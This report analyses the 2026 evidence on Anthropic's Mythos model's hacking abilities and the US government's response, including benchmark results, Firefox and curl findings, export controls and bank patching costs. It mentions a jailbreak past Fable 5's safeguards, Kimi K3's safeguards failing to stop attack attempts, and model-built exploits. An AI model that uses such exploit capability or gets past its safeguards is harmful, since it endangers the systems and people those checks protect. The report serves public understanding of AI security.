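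In a June review, the research group Epoch AI identified the stronger version as the one Project Glasswing's participants had received on 7 April, and the weaker one as an earlier internal version. So Anthropic hadn't necessarily improved the model between the tests. The first official test, which people quoted for weeks, was done on a less capable model than the one the participants already had.

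AISI also tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't say how far above, because Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks every time and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. AISI also had only these six tasks to go on, and had timed few human experts on them. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the shortage of hard tests had become a general problem.

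These numbers partly support critics such as Marcus who called Mythos incremental, since earlier models had been improving quickly too. But doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year, so a model exactly on that trend would still have been far more capable than anything banks had faced the previous spring.

### What AISLE's small models recognised

The AISLE test that many sceptics cited in April measured a different skill. Fort explained in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE took vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the code containing each one, and asked small, cheap models to assess it. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Anthropic's price for Mythos input.

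The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder to spot. One small model identified the whole problem and proposed a nearly correct fix, and another came close. The others mostly missed the flaw, and one that had done very well on FreeBSD labelled the OpenBSD code secure. Fort concluded that no model is best at everything, and that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model itself.

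In a real search, though, much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and nearly all of the code in them is sound. AISLE had shown its models the right few lines, explained how the program used them, and often hinted at what to consider. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on what these models would achieve searching on their own.

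A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and repeated it with six models, running each three times on each version. All 18 runs on the original code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code wrongly reported one. Only one model was right every time. For most of these models, then, reporting a flaw in the original code was weak evidence that they could tell dangerous code from safe code.

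In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 sections, a tool that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,660 false reports. The rate would surely be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a flaw than repaired code does, but AISLE didn't measure that rate.

Fort argued that well-designed software can narrow the search before the model analyzes the code and filter out false alarms afterwards. AISLE's record supports this better than its experiment does. By April its system, which can use models from different companies, had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders had validated, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. AISLE later pointed out that a project at UC Berkeley ranked it first in the world in three of eight categories of AI vulnerability discovery. But AISLE's specialists built the system, so its success doesn't show what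 a novice could do with a cheap model.

*Code-Augur* (2026) provides limited evidence for the same conclusion. It describes a system running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, that found a flaw Mythos had originally reported in wolfSSL, another encryption program. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. This was only one flaw, and the researchers already knew the program contained it.

AISLE's evidence about exploits is much thinner. None of the models it tested found the method Mythos had used to get round the main obstacle in the FreeBSD attack. Several suggested other methods, but AISLE didn't test whether they worked. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported AISLE's results together with a second, similar study, and despite its headline noted that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos in building exploits. Fort wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable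 "to an outstanding degree", but he disputed the suggestion that nobody else had anything like it.

### Firefox and curl

Curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five flaws that a Mythos scan had reported. Mozilla, however, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, all of them found by Mythos.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. About 37 of Mozilla's other fixes in April also came from Mythos, so the model accounted for nearly three-quarters of that month's 423 fixes.

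Mozilla had an advantage over curl because it could use the model itself, while curl's Stenberg had only a report from somebody else's scan. Mozilla had also spent weeks building a system that directs a model at one file after another, has it write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and drops the report if the test doesn't trigger the flaw. Mozilla first used this system with Claude Opus 4.6, and its monthly fixes had already risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026.

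In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin inferred from these monthly figures that Mozilla's system and Mythos had each made a large difference. That is plausible, but Mozilla didn't publish how much it had searched with each model, so a better model, a longer search or both could explain the jump from about 65 to 423.

Mozilla rates Firefox flaws "high severity" if they cause certain kinds of crash, because it assumes that a determined attacker might manage to exploit them. It doesn't usually build an exploit to confirm this, so a flaw with this rating won't necessarily let somebody break into Firefox.

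Mozilla's logs also contain some of the best evidence on how such models perform against a deliberate defence. The models tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before, but every attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser. This is encouraging for banks with several layers of defence, though the evidence covers only one defence in one program.

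Mozilla said "an elite human researcher" could have found every bug it had seen. The Next Web replied that no human team could have found 271 bugs so quickly. The number and speed matter more to a bank, because it has to repair every serious flaw, however ordinary.

Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* summarises the disagreement that followed, in which some people concluded that Mythos was hype and others that curl was exceptionally secure. Later findings weakened the second explanation. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026. Some of those came before the Mythos scan and others may be in newer code, but the scan very probably missed many.

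One of the 81 was among the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a researcher at Anthropic reported it in September after using OSS Scanner, the company's new scanning service for open-source software. The May result was a fair account of one scan, but it was a poor measure of how many flaws curl contained or how many an AI model could find by searching repeatedly.

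The same service later supplied some of the figures on false alarms that Khlaaf had found missing in April. In November it sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary, non-security bugs and rejected four. These figures may not apply to Mythos, because Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed which model the service uses.

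Even accurate reports take time to handle. In October Stenberg's team began handling minor vulnerabilities in public because an "avalanche" of reports had brought its main developers close to their limit.

### Why practitioners thought the response overblown

Security specialists had described the same bottleneck in May, in a Reuters analysis that TechCentral republished. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went well beyond what anyone knew about its use in practice. He blamed a communication gap between practitioners and policymakers.

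An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access, whom Reuters didn't name, said, much as Lindner had, that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". The hard part, the researcher said, was checking the reports, deciding which mattered, and fixing the flaws without breaking anything. The researcher did see one change that would help both attackers and defenders. Mythos could work from less detailed instructions than earlier models, so its users needed less skill. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, said the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, but only organisations with enough computing power and a well-designed set-up would get the most out of it.

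Reuters quoted only a few people, and some had commercial interests. Semgrep, like Cisco, sells security tools. But the people quoted were describing daily work that most policymakers had never done, and curl's later difficulties support what they said.

The practitioners' diagnosis fits the central bankers' case better than the word "overblown" suggests. If companies already had more flaws than they could fix, a tool that found more would add to the backlog, and slow patching was one of the officials' main worries. The two sides disagreed mainly over how soon attackers could take advantage. Practitioners doubted that a model like Mythos would immediately give criminals new abilities. But the same article mentioned Google's announcement on 11 May that a major crime group had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and had planned to exploit it on a large scale.

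*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave a further reason for calm, which was that most intrusions don't depend on clever exploits. In one dataset, 82% of intrusions in 2025 involved no malicious software, and the security company Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in how organisations handle logins and identities mattered in almost 90% of its investigations. AI was mostly making familiar methods faster and cheaper, and moderately skilled groups benefited most. CSIS advised governments not to design policy around speculative worst cases.

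These figures are a good argument against spending the whole security budget on exotic attacks, but they come from a year when criminals had weaker models and often didn't need exploits. They don't show what the same groups would do once exploits became easy to obtain.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, was the most systematic attempt to settle the matter. It considered building exploits and finding vulnerabilities separately and reached different conclusions about each.

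For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If the trend had held, a model this good would have appeared in about November 2026. Even a three-month lead is a real jump, but it would mean banks had only three months less warning than they could have expected.

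GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months. The two models' intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the gap between them. Newer and harder tests separate them more clearly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed *ExploitBench* (2026), which gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos used 18 of them to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome. GPT-5.5 and the other models mostly stalled at earlier stages.

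In November, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) again described the gap as large. On one test, Mythos scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic sold to the public.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why so many people had thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Some comparisons had used the weaker, early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, for example, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same score AISI had published for Mythos in April. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. The BIS economists' figures, which put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, may have had one of these problems.

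Epoch AI's index isn't wholly independent of the companies. Some of its scores came from the developers' own reports, and one of the four tests that contributed most to the result for Mythos was Anthropic's. But the other three came from outside the company, and they support the same conclusion.

Epoch AI knew of no public test hard enough to separate the best models at finding vulnerabilities, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times that level, in May. A better model may not explain all of this increase, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in free use at the same time. If the number of flaws found is proportional to spending, organisations that spent four times as much on searching would have found four times as many flaws with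 no improvement in the model. Nobody outside these organisations knows how much their spending rose, so the count can't show how much better Mythos was on a fixed budget.

Epoch AI thought Mythos's clearer advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Being able to build exploits can help reduce false alarms, because a model can use an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI acknowledged that much of the evidence came from companies that had received free access. It counted all four rejected reports at curl as false positives, although Stenberg had classed one as an ordinary bug.

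Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to patch much faster.

### How close the open models came

In July official testers at AISI went beyond AISLE's recognition tests and measured what open models could do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned against using the new figure to predict how long open models would take to match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5, which was one of the largest it had observed.

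The open models were much cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, and a cheaper attack is of little use to a criminal if it stops partway.

Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish its weights by 27 July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. On *ExploitBench* it never ran code of its choosing, which the best American models did with an average of 20 of the 41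 flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

In these tests, a little over three months after the Mythos announcement, a model intended for anyone to download could occasionally take over an undefended network, but couldn't yet build the most serious kind of exploit. The tests mostly measured attacking, so they don't settle Stamos's forecast that open models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

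### Which doubts from April survived

Marcus's claim that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors doesn't hold for exploits, but it may hold for finding vulnerabilities. Schneier went too far in June when he denied that Mythos was any better at finding them, because the public evidence couldn't show that.

The complaint about sandboxing still largely holds. *ExploitBench* kept the browser's standard protections on, unlike Anthropic's Firefox test, but its highest score is for running code inside the sandbox, which an attacker would still have to escape. The strongest outside evidence about exploits therefore concerns one stage of an attack. AISI tested the later stages on simulated networks without defenders.

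AISLE's supporters were right that cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but this did not mean that such models could replace Mythos. Khlaaf's request for error rates still looks justified, because months later the best public figures covered only one program and came from that program's maintainers. The practitioners' claim that fixing flaws was harder than finding them has needed the least correction.

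Wiblin later regretted telling his audience in April that Mythos could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He wrote that Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that the model could get into every fully updated system, and that finding serious flaws in a system isn't the same as combining enough of them to break in. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

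He also argued that it mattered little to the public whether Mythos was unique, because similar abilities in several models would call for a stronger response. By mid-August, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones, the two best in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

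## What the administration's later dealings with Anthropic show about motive

The tests do not settle the question of motive. When Pandora voiced its suspicions on 10 April, nobody could know how the administration would later treat Anthropic. The administration's dealings with the company over the next eight months make some explanations of the April meeting much less likely than others.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

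If Bessent called in the bankers to pressure Anthropic, he would have had reason to steer banks away from the company's products. Officials would probably have offered to relent if Anthropic gave the Pentagon what it wanted. They would also have treated Anthropic more harshly than competitors with similar models.

If the administration wanted to end the quarrel, the alarm gave it an excuse to deal with a company it had publicly dropped. One would then expect friendly meetings soon afterwards, arrangements for agencies to use Mythos, and eventually a settlement with the Pentagon or a serious attempt at one.

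An official worried only about the banks would have kept working on the problem after press coverage declined. That official would also have been concerned about other companies' models and wanted banks to have Mythos for their own defence.

Another possibility is that the agencies had no common plan and each pursued its own responsibilities. In that case officials would contradict each other, sometimes in the same week, and argue about who was in charge. This is compatible with any of the other explanations, since Bessent could have had a clear purpose even if the administration as a whole did not.

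Later events are only indirect evidence of what Bessent was thinking on 7 April, because an official can call a meeting to protect the banks and discover a week later that it is politically useful.

### The advice to test Mythos

Besides warning the bankers, Bessent and Powell told them to take Mythos seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to people familiar with the meeting quoted in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The officials mentioned no specific threat to financial institutions. By 13 April Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were among the banks testing the model.

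Bessent was recommending Anthropic's product to the country's largest banks five weeks after dropping the company from his own department. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory that the alarm was meant to hurt Anthropic. The Next Web's *The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic* called the two policies openly contradictory. They conflicted more in spirit than in law, because the designation covers Pentagon work, not banks. But the article was right that the advice helped Anthropic, since every bank that adopted Mythos would make the designation look more absurd.

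The advice is about equally consistent with concern for banks and with a wish to rehabilitate Anthropic. Someone worried about bank security would want banks to find their flaws before attackers do, and recommending Anthropic to Wall Street was one of the best ways to restore its standing.

### The thaw of mid-April

Civilian agencies soon wanted the model as well. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments by email that the White House budget office was setting up protections that would let them begin using Mythos, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. Three days later a spokesperson for the budget office said that it was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Both statements can be true, because Barbaccia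 had not promised access or given a date.

In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an administration official gave a practical reason for the agencies' interest in Mythos. The official said the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has no use for autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's restrictions do not hinder it. The official also said there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon.

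A second official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Pandora hinted that the government was using the alarm against Anthropic, while this official thought Anthropic was using it to rebuild its relationship with the government. Anthropic had a reason to do so, having lost its Pentagon business. But the official also thought the government had a duty to evaluate every leading model, so the criticism didn't imply that officials should have ignored Mythos.

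On Friday 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, at the White House, and Bessent joined them. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Trump adviser said that everyone was complaining about the drama and that Wiles was to hear Amodei out and start finding a way forward. Both sides went in wanting to keep the Pentagon fight separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he wanted "to make sure everyone is on the same page". The White House called the meeting introductory and "productive and constructive", and Anthropic was similarly polite.

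The adviser's account is good evidence that by 17 April the White House wanted to end its conflict with Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about the meeting with the bankers ten days earlier. None of these reports describes a plan to make peace before Mythos came out. They describe agencies asking for the model because of what it could do, which suggests that the alarm led to the improvement in relations rather than the reverse.

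Relations continued to improve for the rest of April. On 21 April Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to VPN Central's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 29 April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. A person quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) said other agencies didn't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

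Part of the Pentagon was using Mythos while the government's lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Two sources said the National Security Agency, which the Pentagon oversees, had the model, and one of them said it was in wider use within the department (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April). The sources didn't know how the agency was using it, but most organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

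The White House was not simply being generous to Anthropic, though. At the end of April it opposed the company's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing the additional organisations with the government.

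That objection is consistent with almost any explanation. It limited Anthropic's business, as someone hostile to the company would want, but it also limited how many people could use a dangerous tool. An official who believed computing power was short may have wanted the government to be served first. The objection is harder to reconcile with a concern only for defenders, because some of them would have had to wait longer for the model.

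### What Bessent did after the headlines faded

Bessent kept warning about the danger to banks, saying on Fox News on 3 May that Americans should be concerned about AI-driven hacks of their bank accounts (Penley (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*). Without naming Mythos, he described it as a "step change" in one model and said he expected the same from other companies. Mentioning other companies would have been odd if he had meant to single out Anthropic.

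Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (22 May 2026) that Bessent had clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over their respective roles. Several officials said Bessent thought Cairncross was not moving fast enough to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure. This is some of the best evidence that Bessent's concern was real, because pressing it in private on a colleague in the same administration did nothing to punish or rescue Anthropic.

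Mueller's June report, which traced part of his concern to banks' warnings about payment networks, also shows how much was at stake. The Treasury and banks with Federal Reserve accounts use the Fed's Fedwire system to send money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, or roughly $4.6 trillion every working day. Private alternatives could not carry all of it.

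These figures explain why a finance minister would worry about even a small chance of an outage, but they don't show that Mythos could have caused one. Nobody has published a test of the model against anything like Fedwire. Powell also had his own reason to attend the April meeting, since the Fed runs Fedwire, and this supports the view of Bloomberg's sources that his presence pointed to a financial worry.

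The banks' warnings were partly self-interested. Mueller noted that banks also call it a risk to let other kinds of companies use the Fed's payment systems, and those companies compete with them. Her article doesn't date the warnings, so it is unclear how many reached Bessent before 7 April.

Bessent also gained from the alarm in a way unrelated to Anthropic. He helped shape Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which set up voluntary AI model testing run by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. That month he was calling himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", and by October there was speculation that he would become the administration's "AI czar". He would have had reason to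 complain that Cairncross was slow whether he was ambitious or worried, so the dispute doesn't show which motive he had. Mueller's account somewhat supports worry, because banks had been raising the problem with payments for years.

Bessent sounded very different in an interview with Axios published on 3 October. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. He was responding to a September call by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for the industry to slow its most advanced work, so the remark is not evidence that he regretted the spring alarm. He said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so, and that the United States could not lose its lead over China.

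Bessent still believed in precautions. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) quoted him as saying "we have to be prepared for every occasion", and the government was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. The April alarm met his own standard because it came with something for the banks to do. His remarks show little about his motives in April beyond the fact that his worry about banks never turned into support for regulating AI companies.

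### The export controls of June

In June the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market, as the theory of pressure predicts. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful version, Mythos 5, for restricted use. On Friday 12 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS News. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a source who said Bessent was the first official to hear of it.

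At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei that day and sent a letter imposing export controls. The controls required Anthropic to get US approval before any foreign national used either model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. When Amodei called back to tell Lutnick this, Lutnick answered that switching them off was the goal.

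Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation rejected their first changes as inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the Commerce Department told the company it would relax the controls on Mythos, and four days later it lifted those on Fable. Access returned on 1 July, and Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

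The case that this was political is fairly strong. More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter saying that other companies' models could already do everything the jailbreak exposed. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it would not flatter the president. Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April. Anthropic hired an outside expert to examine the jailbreak, and a former White House official mocked her because her profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats.

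Trump's explanation also had little to do with software. Asked whether he considered Anthropic a threat, he answered "not now, but a week ago, maybe", as Quartz (2026) reported, and praised Amodei for responding quickly. The interview came out on 19 June, when both models were still switched off and Anthropic's engineers had not yet satisfied the government's specialists, so it was mainly Amodei's behaviour that had changed by then.

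Other facts point away from a vendetta. The complaint came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The administration first asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and when he refused, Bessent told him it was "a bad decision". OpenAI also received a request, and on 26 June it announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6. So the two companies may have been treated differently partly because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't. The government also required only a set of technical fixes to restore access. There are no reports that officials asked Anthropic to allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which is what the Pentagon wanted.

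The controls also hurt the people Bessent had said he wanted to protect, since anyone using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access for at least two weeks. One official told Politico that a company can't warn that its product might destroy the world "and then not expect the government to be involved". This is a fair point about Anthropic's April announcement, and it suggests that the alarm gave the administration a justification for acting in June, but that doesn't mean Bessent raised the alarm for that purpose. The jailbreak involved a model Anthropic had not yet released in April, when officials were urging banks to use its predecessor.

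### A designation that outlasted the thaw

By September the Commerce Department had reconciled with Anthropic. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked." A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

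The courts had split in a similar way. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside one of the two designations. She found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson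 dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, and that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts disagreed about motive as well as law. Lin found, as she had provisionally in March, that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found the two conclusions inconsistent. But on either account, the Pentagon's grievance was about Claude's restrictions and the argument over them, not about hacking.

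Michael himself kept the two matters apart, even though he was one of Anthropic's fiercest opponents and had good reason to cite Mythos's hacking abilities as further proof that the company was dangerous. In May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No later ruling is known, so the surviving designation was still in force at the start of December.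 Lin has permanently blocked the other designation, but The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised that contractors have to treat the surviving one as binding on the Pentagon work it covers.

Two days after that filing, Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He spoke the morning after the company's stock market debut, while its shares were falling. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messaging better.

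### How far each explanation fits

A wish to pressure Anthropic is the weakest explanation for the April meeting. The best evidence for it comes from June, and it would have to explain why officials began by recommending the company's product. Hostility to Anthropic plainly affected how the administration treated the company at other times, so Pandora's suspicion was reasonable to raise, but it was probably wrong about the bankers.

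From about 14 April, the White House was looking for a way out of its quarrel with Anthropic, but only for civilian agencies. Wiles and Bessent bypassed the Pentagon instead of settling with it. Nearly eight months later the government was still defending the designation in court, so if someone had staged the banking alarm to end the quarrel, it failed.

Concern for the banks best explains Bessent's conduct, though ambition is a plausible second motive. He raised the subject in public and in private, expected the same danger from other companies, and worried specifically about payments. Concern for the banks explains much less about the rest of the government's conduct, for which a lack of coordination seems the best explanation. Lutnick and Michael contradicted each other within a day, and the National Security Agency used a model from a supplier that its parent department was trying to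 remove.

Several of the most quoted events do little to distinguish between these explanations. The 17 April meeting is consistent with Bessent wanting peace with Anthropic, wanting Mythos for the Treasury, or wanting his colleagues to stop contradicting each other, and he may have wanted all three.

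## What banks found, spent and faced after the alarm, May to December 2026

Even if Bessent was sincerely worried about the banks, he may have misjudged how much danger they were in. Better evidence of the danger began to appear in May, after some banks had run Mythos on their own software. By December, the evidence also included repair bills, demands from supervisors and several real attacks.

### Many small flaws

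A handful of the largest American lenders had Mythos by 12 May, when Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported on their findings. A source put the total at several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity. Such flaws rarely worry a bank individually, but several sources said Mythos was expert at chaining them together into one serious attack.

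Suppose a bank's staff website has three minor flaws. One reveals employees' usernames, another allows unlimited guesses at a password, and the third lets any logged-in employee open the administrators' page. A security team might reasonably leave each of them until next month, but an attacker who uses them in order can take over the site. People easily miss such combinations because there are so many. A thousand minor flaws make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If a model can find the combinations that attackers could use, fixing a backlog that banks had long tolerated becomes urgent.

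The banks were therefore fixing some flaws within days, when they might previously have left them for weeks. Two people told Reuters that banks might have to take systems offline more often as a result.

These findings partly contradict Schneier and Lie, who had expected Mythos to do worst on specialised software such as banks'. A source at a major bank said the model was particularly good at finding flaws in both proprietary and open-source code. A senior bank regulator told Reuters that it was as powerful as expected. But nearly everyone who described the findings was anonymous, and nobody said how many of the reports were false alarms or how many of the flaws a cheaper model would also have found. Banks were presumably also searching old systems harder than before, and any good tool would have found some flaws.

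In public, bankers sounded calmer. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", according to S&P Global (2026). JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described it as part of a continuum his bank had long been dealing with. Both were speaking to investors, whom they had no reason to frighten, in mid-April, when the scanning had barely begun.

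Most banks could not run such scans. Euro area banks still had no access to Mythos in early July, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Smaller American banks lacked the money and computing power to use the model, so larger ones passed on what they had learned. According to Joshi's *Banks race to patch new cyber vulnerabilities, and other cybersecurity news*, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks that lacking access was "no excuse for doing nothing".

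### What the repairs cost

The most specific figures came in October from Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, one of the chief executives Bessent and Powell had summoned in April. He said the bank had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, on top of the 3,000 people it already had in that area, and that the contractors were still there. He also told analysts the bank had spent "a couple hundred million plus".

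TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* opened by attributing the spending to bugs that Mythos had found, but Moynihan's figure also covered regulatory issues and doesn't separate the two. The bank had many such issues. On 13 October the Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion, and regulators said the bank had failed to report suspicious transactions and to finish work they had ordered in 2024. As a rough guide, if a contractor costs $200,000 a year, 1,000 of them cost $50 million a quarter.

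Moynihan expected the spending to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. One of Reuters' sources had predicted the opposite in May, calling continual testing of this kind the new normal. Who is right depends on whether the supply of flaws is finite or each new model exposes more of them, a question Stamos raised in April. Searches of curl kept finding flaws after the Mythos scan, which favours the source's prediction.

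Bank of America was spending its own money, which makes the hiring better evidence of real concern than a speech would be. It shows that the bank thought the flaws were worth fixing, though not that criminals would have used them. After the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair raised the danger with the biggest banks, their chief executives could expect regulators to ask what they had done about it, which gave Moynihan another reason to spend.

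Jamie Dimon said JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on the problem full time. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) reported that Daniele Tonella, the chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said separating systems from one another to slow intruders could also delay new features for customers.

### Dimon's tenfold increase

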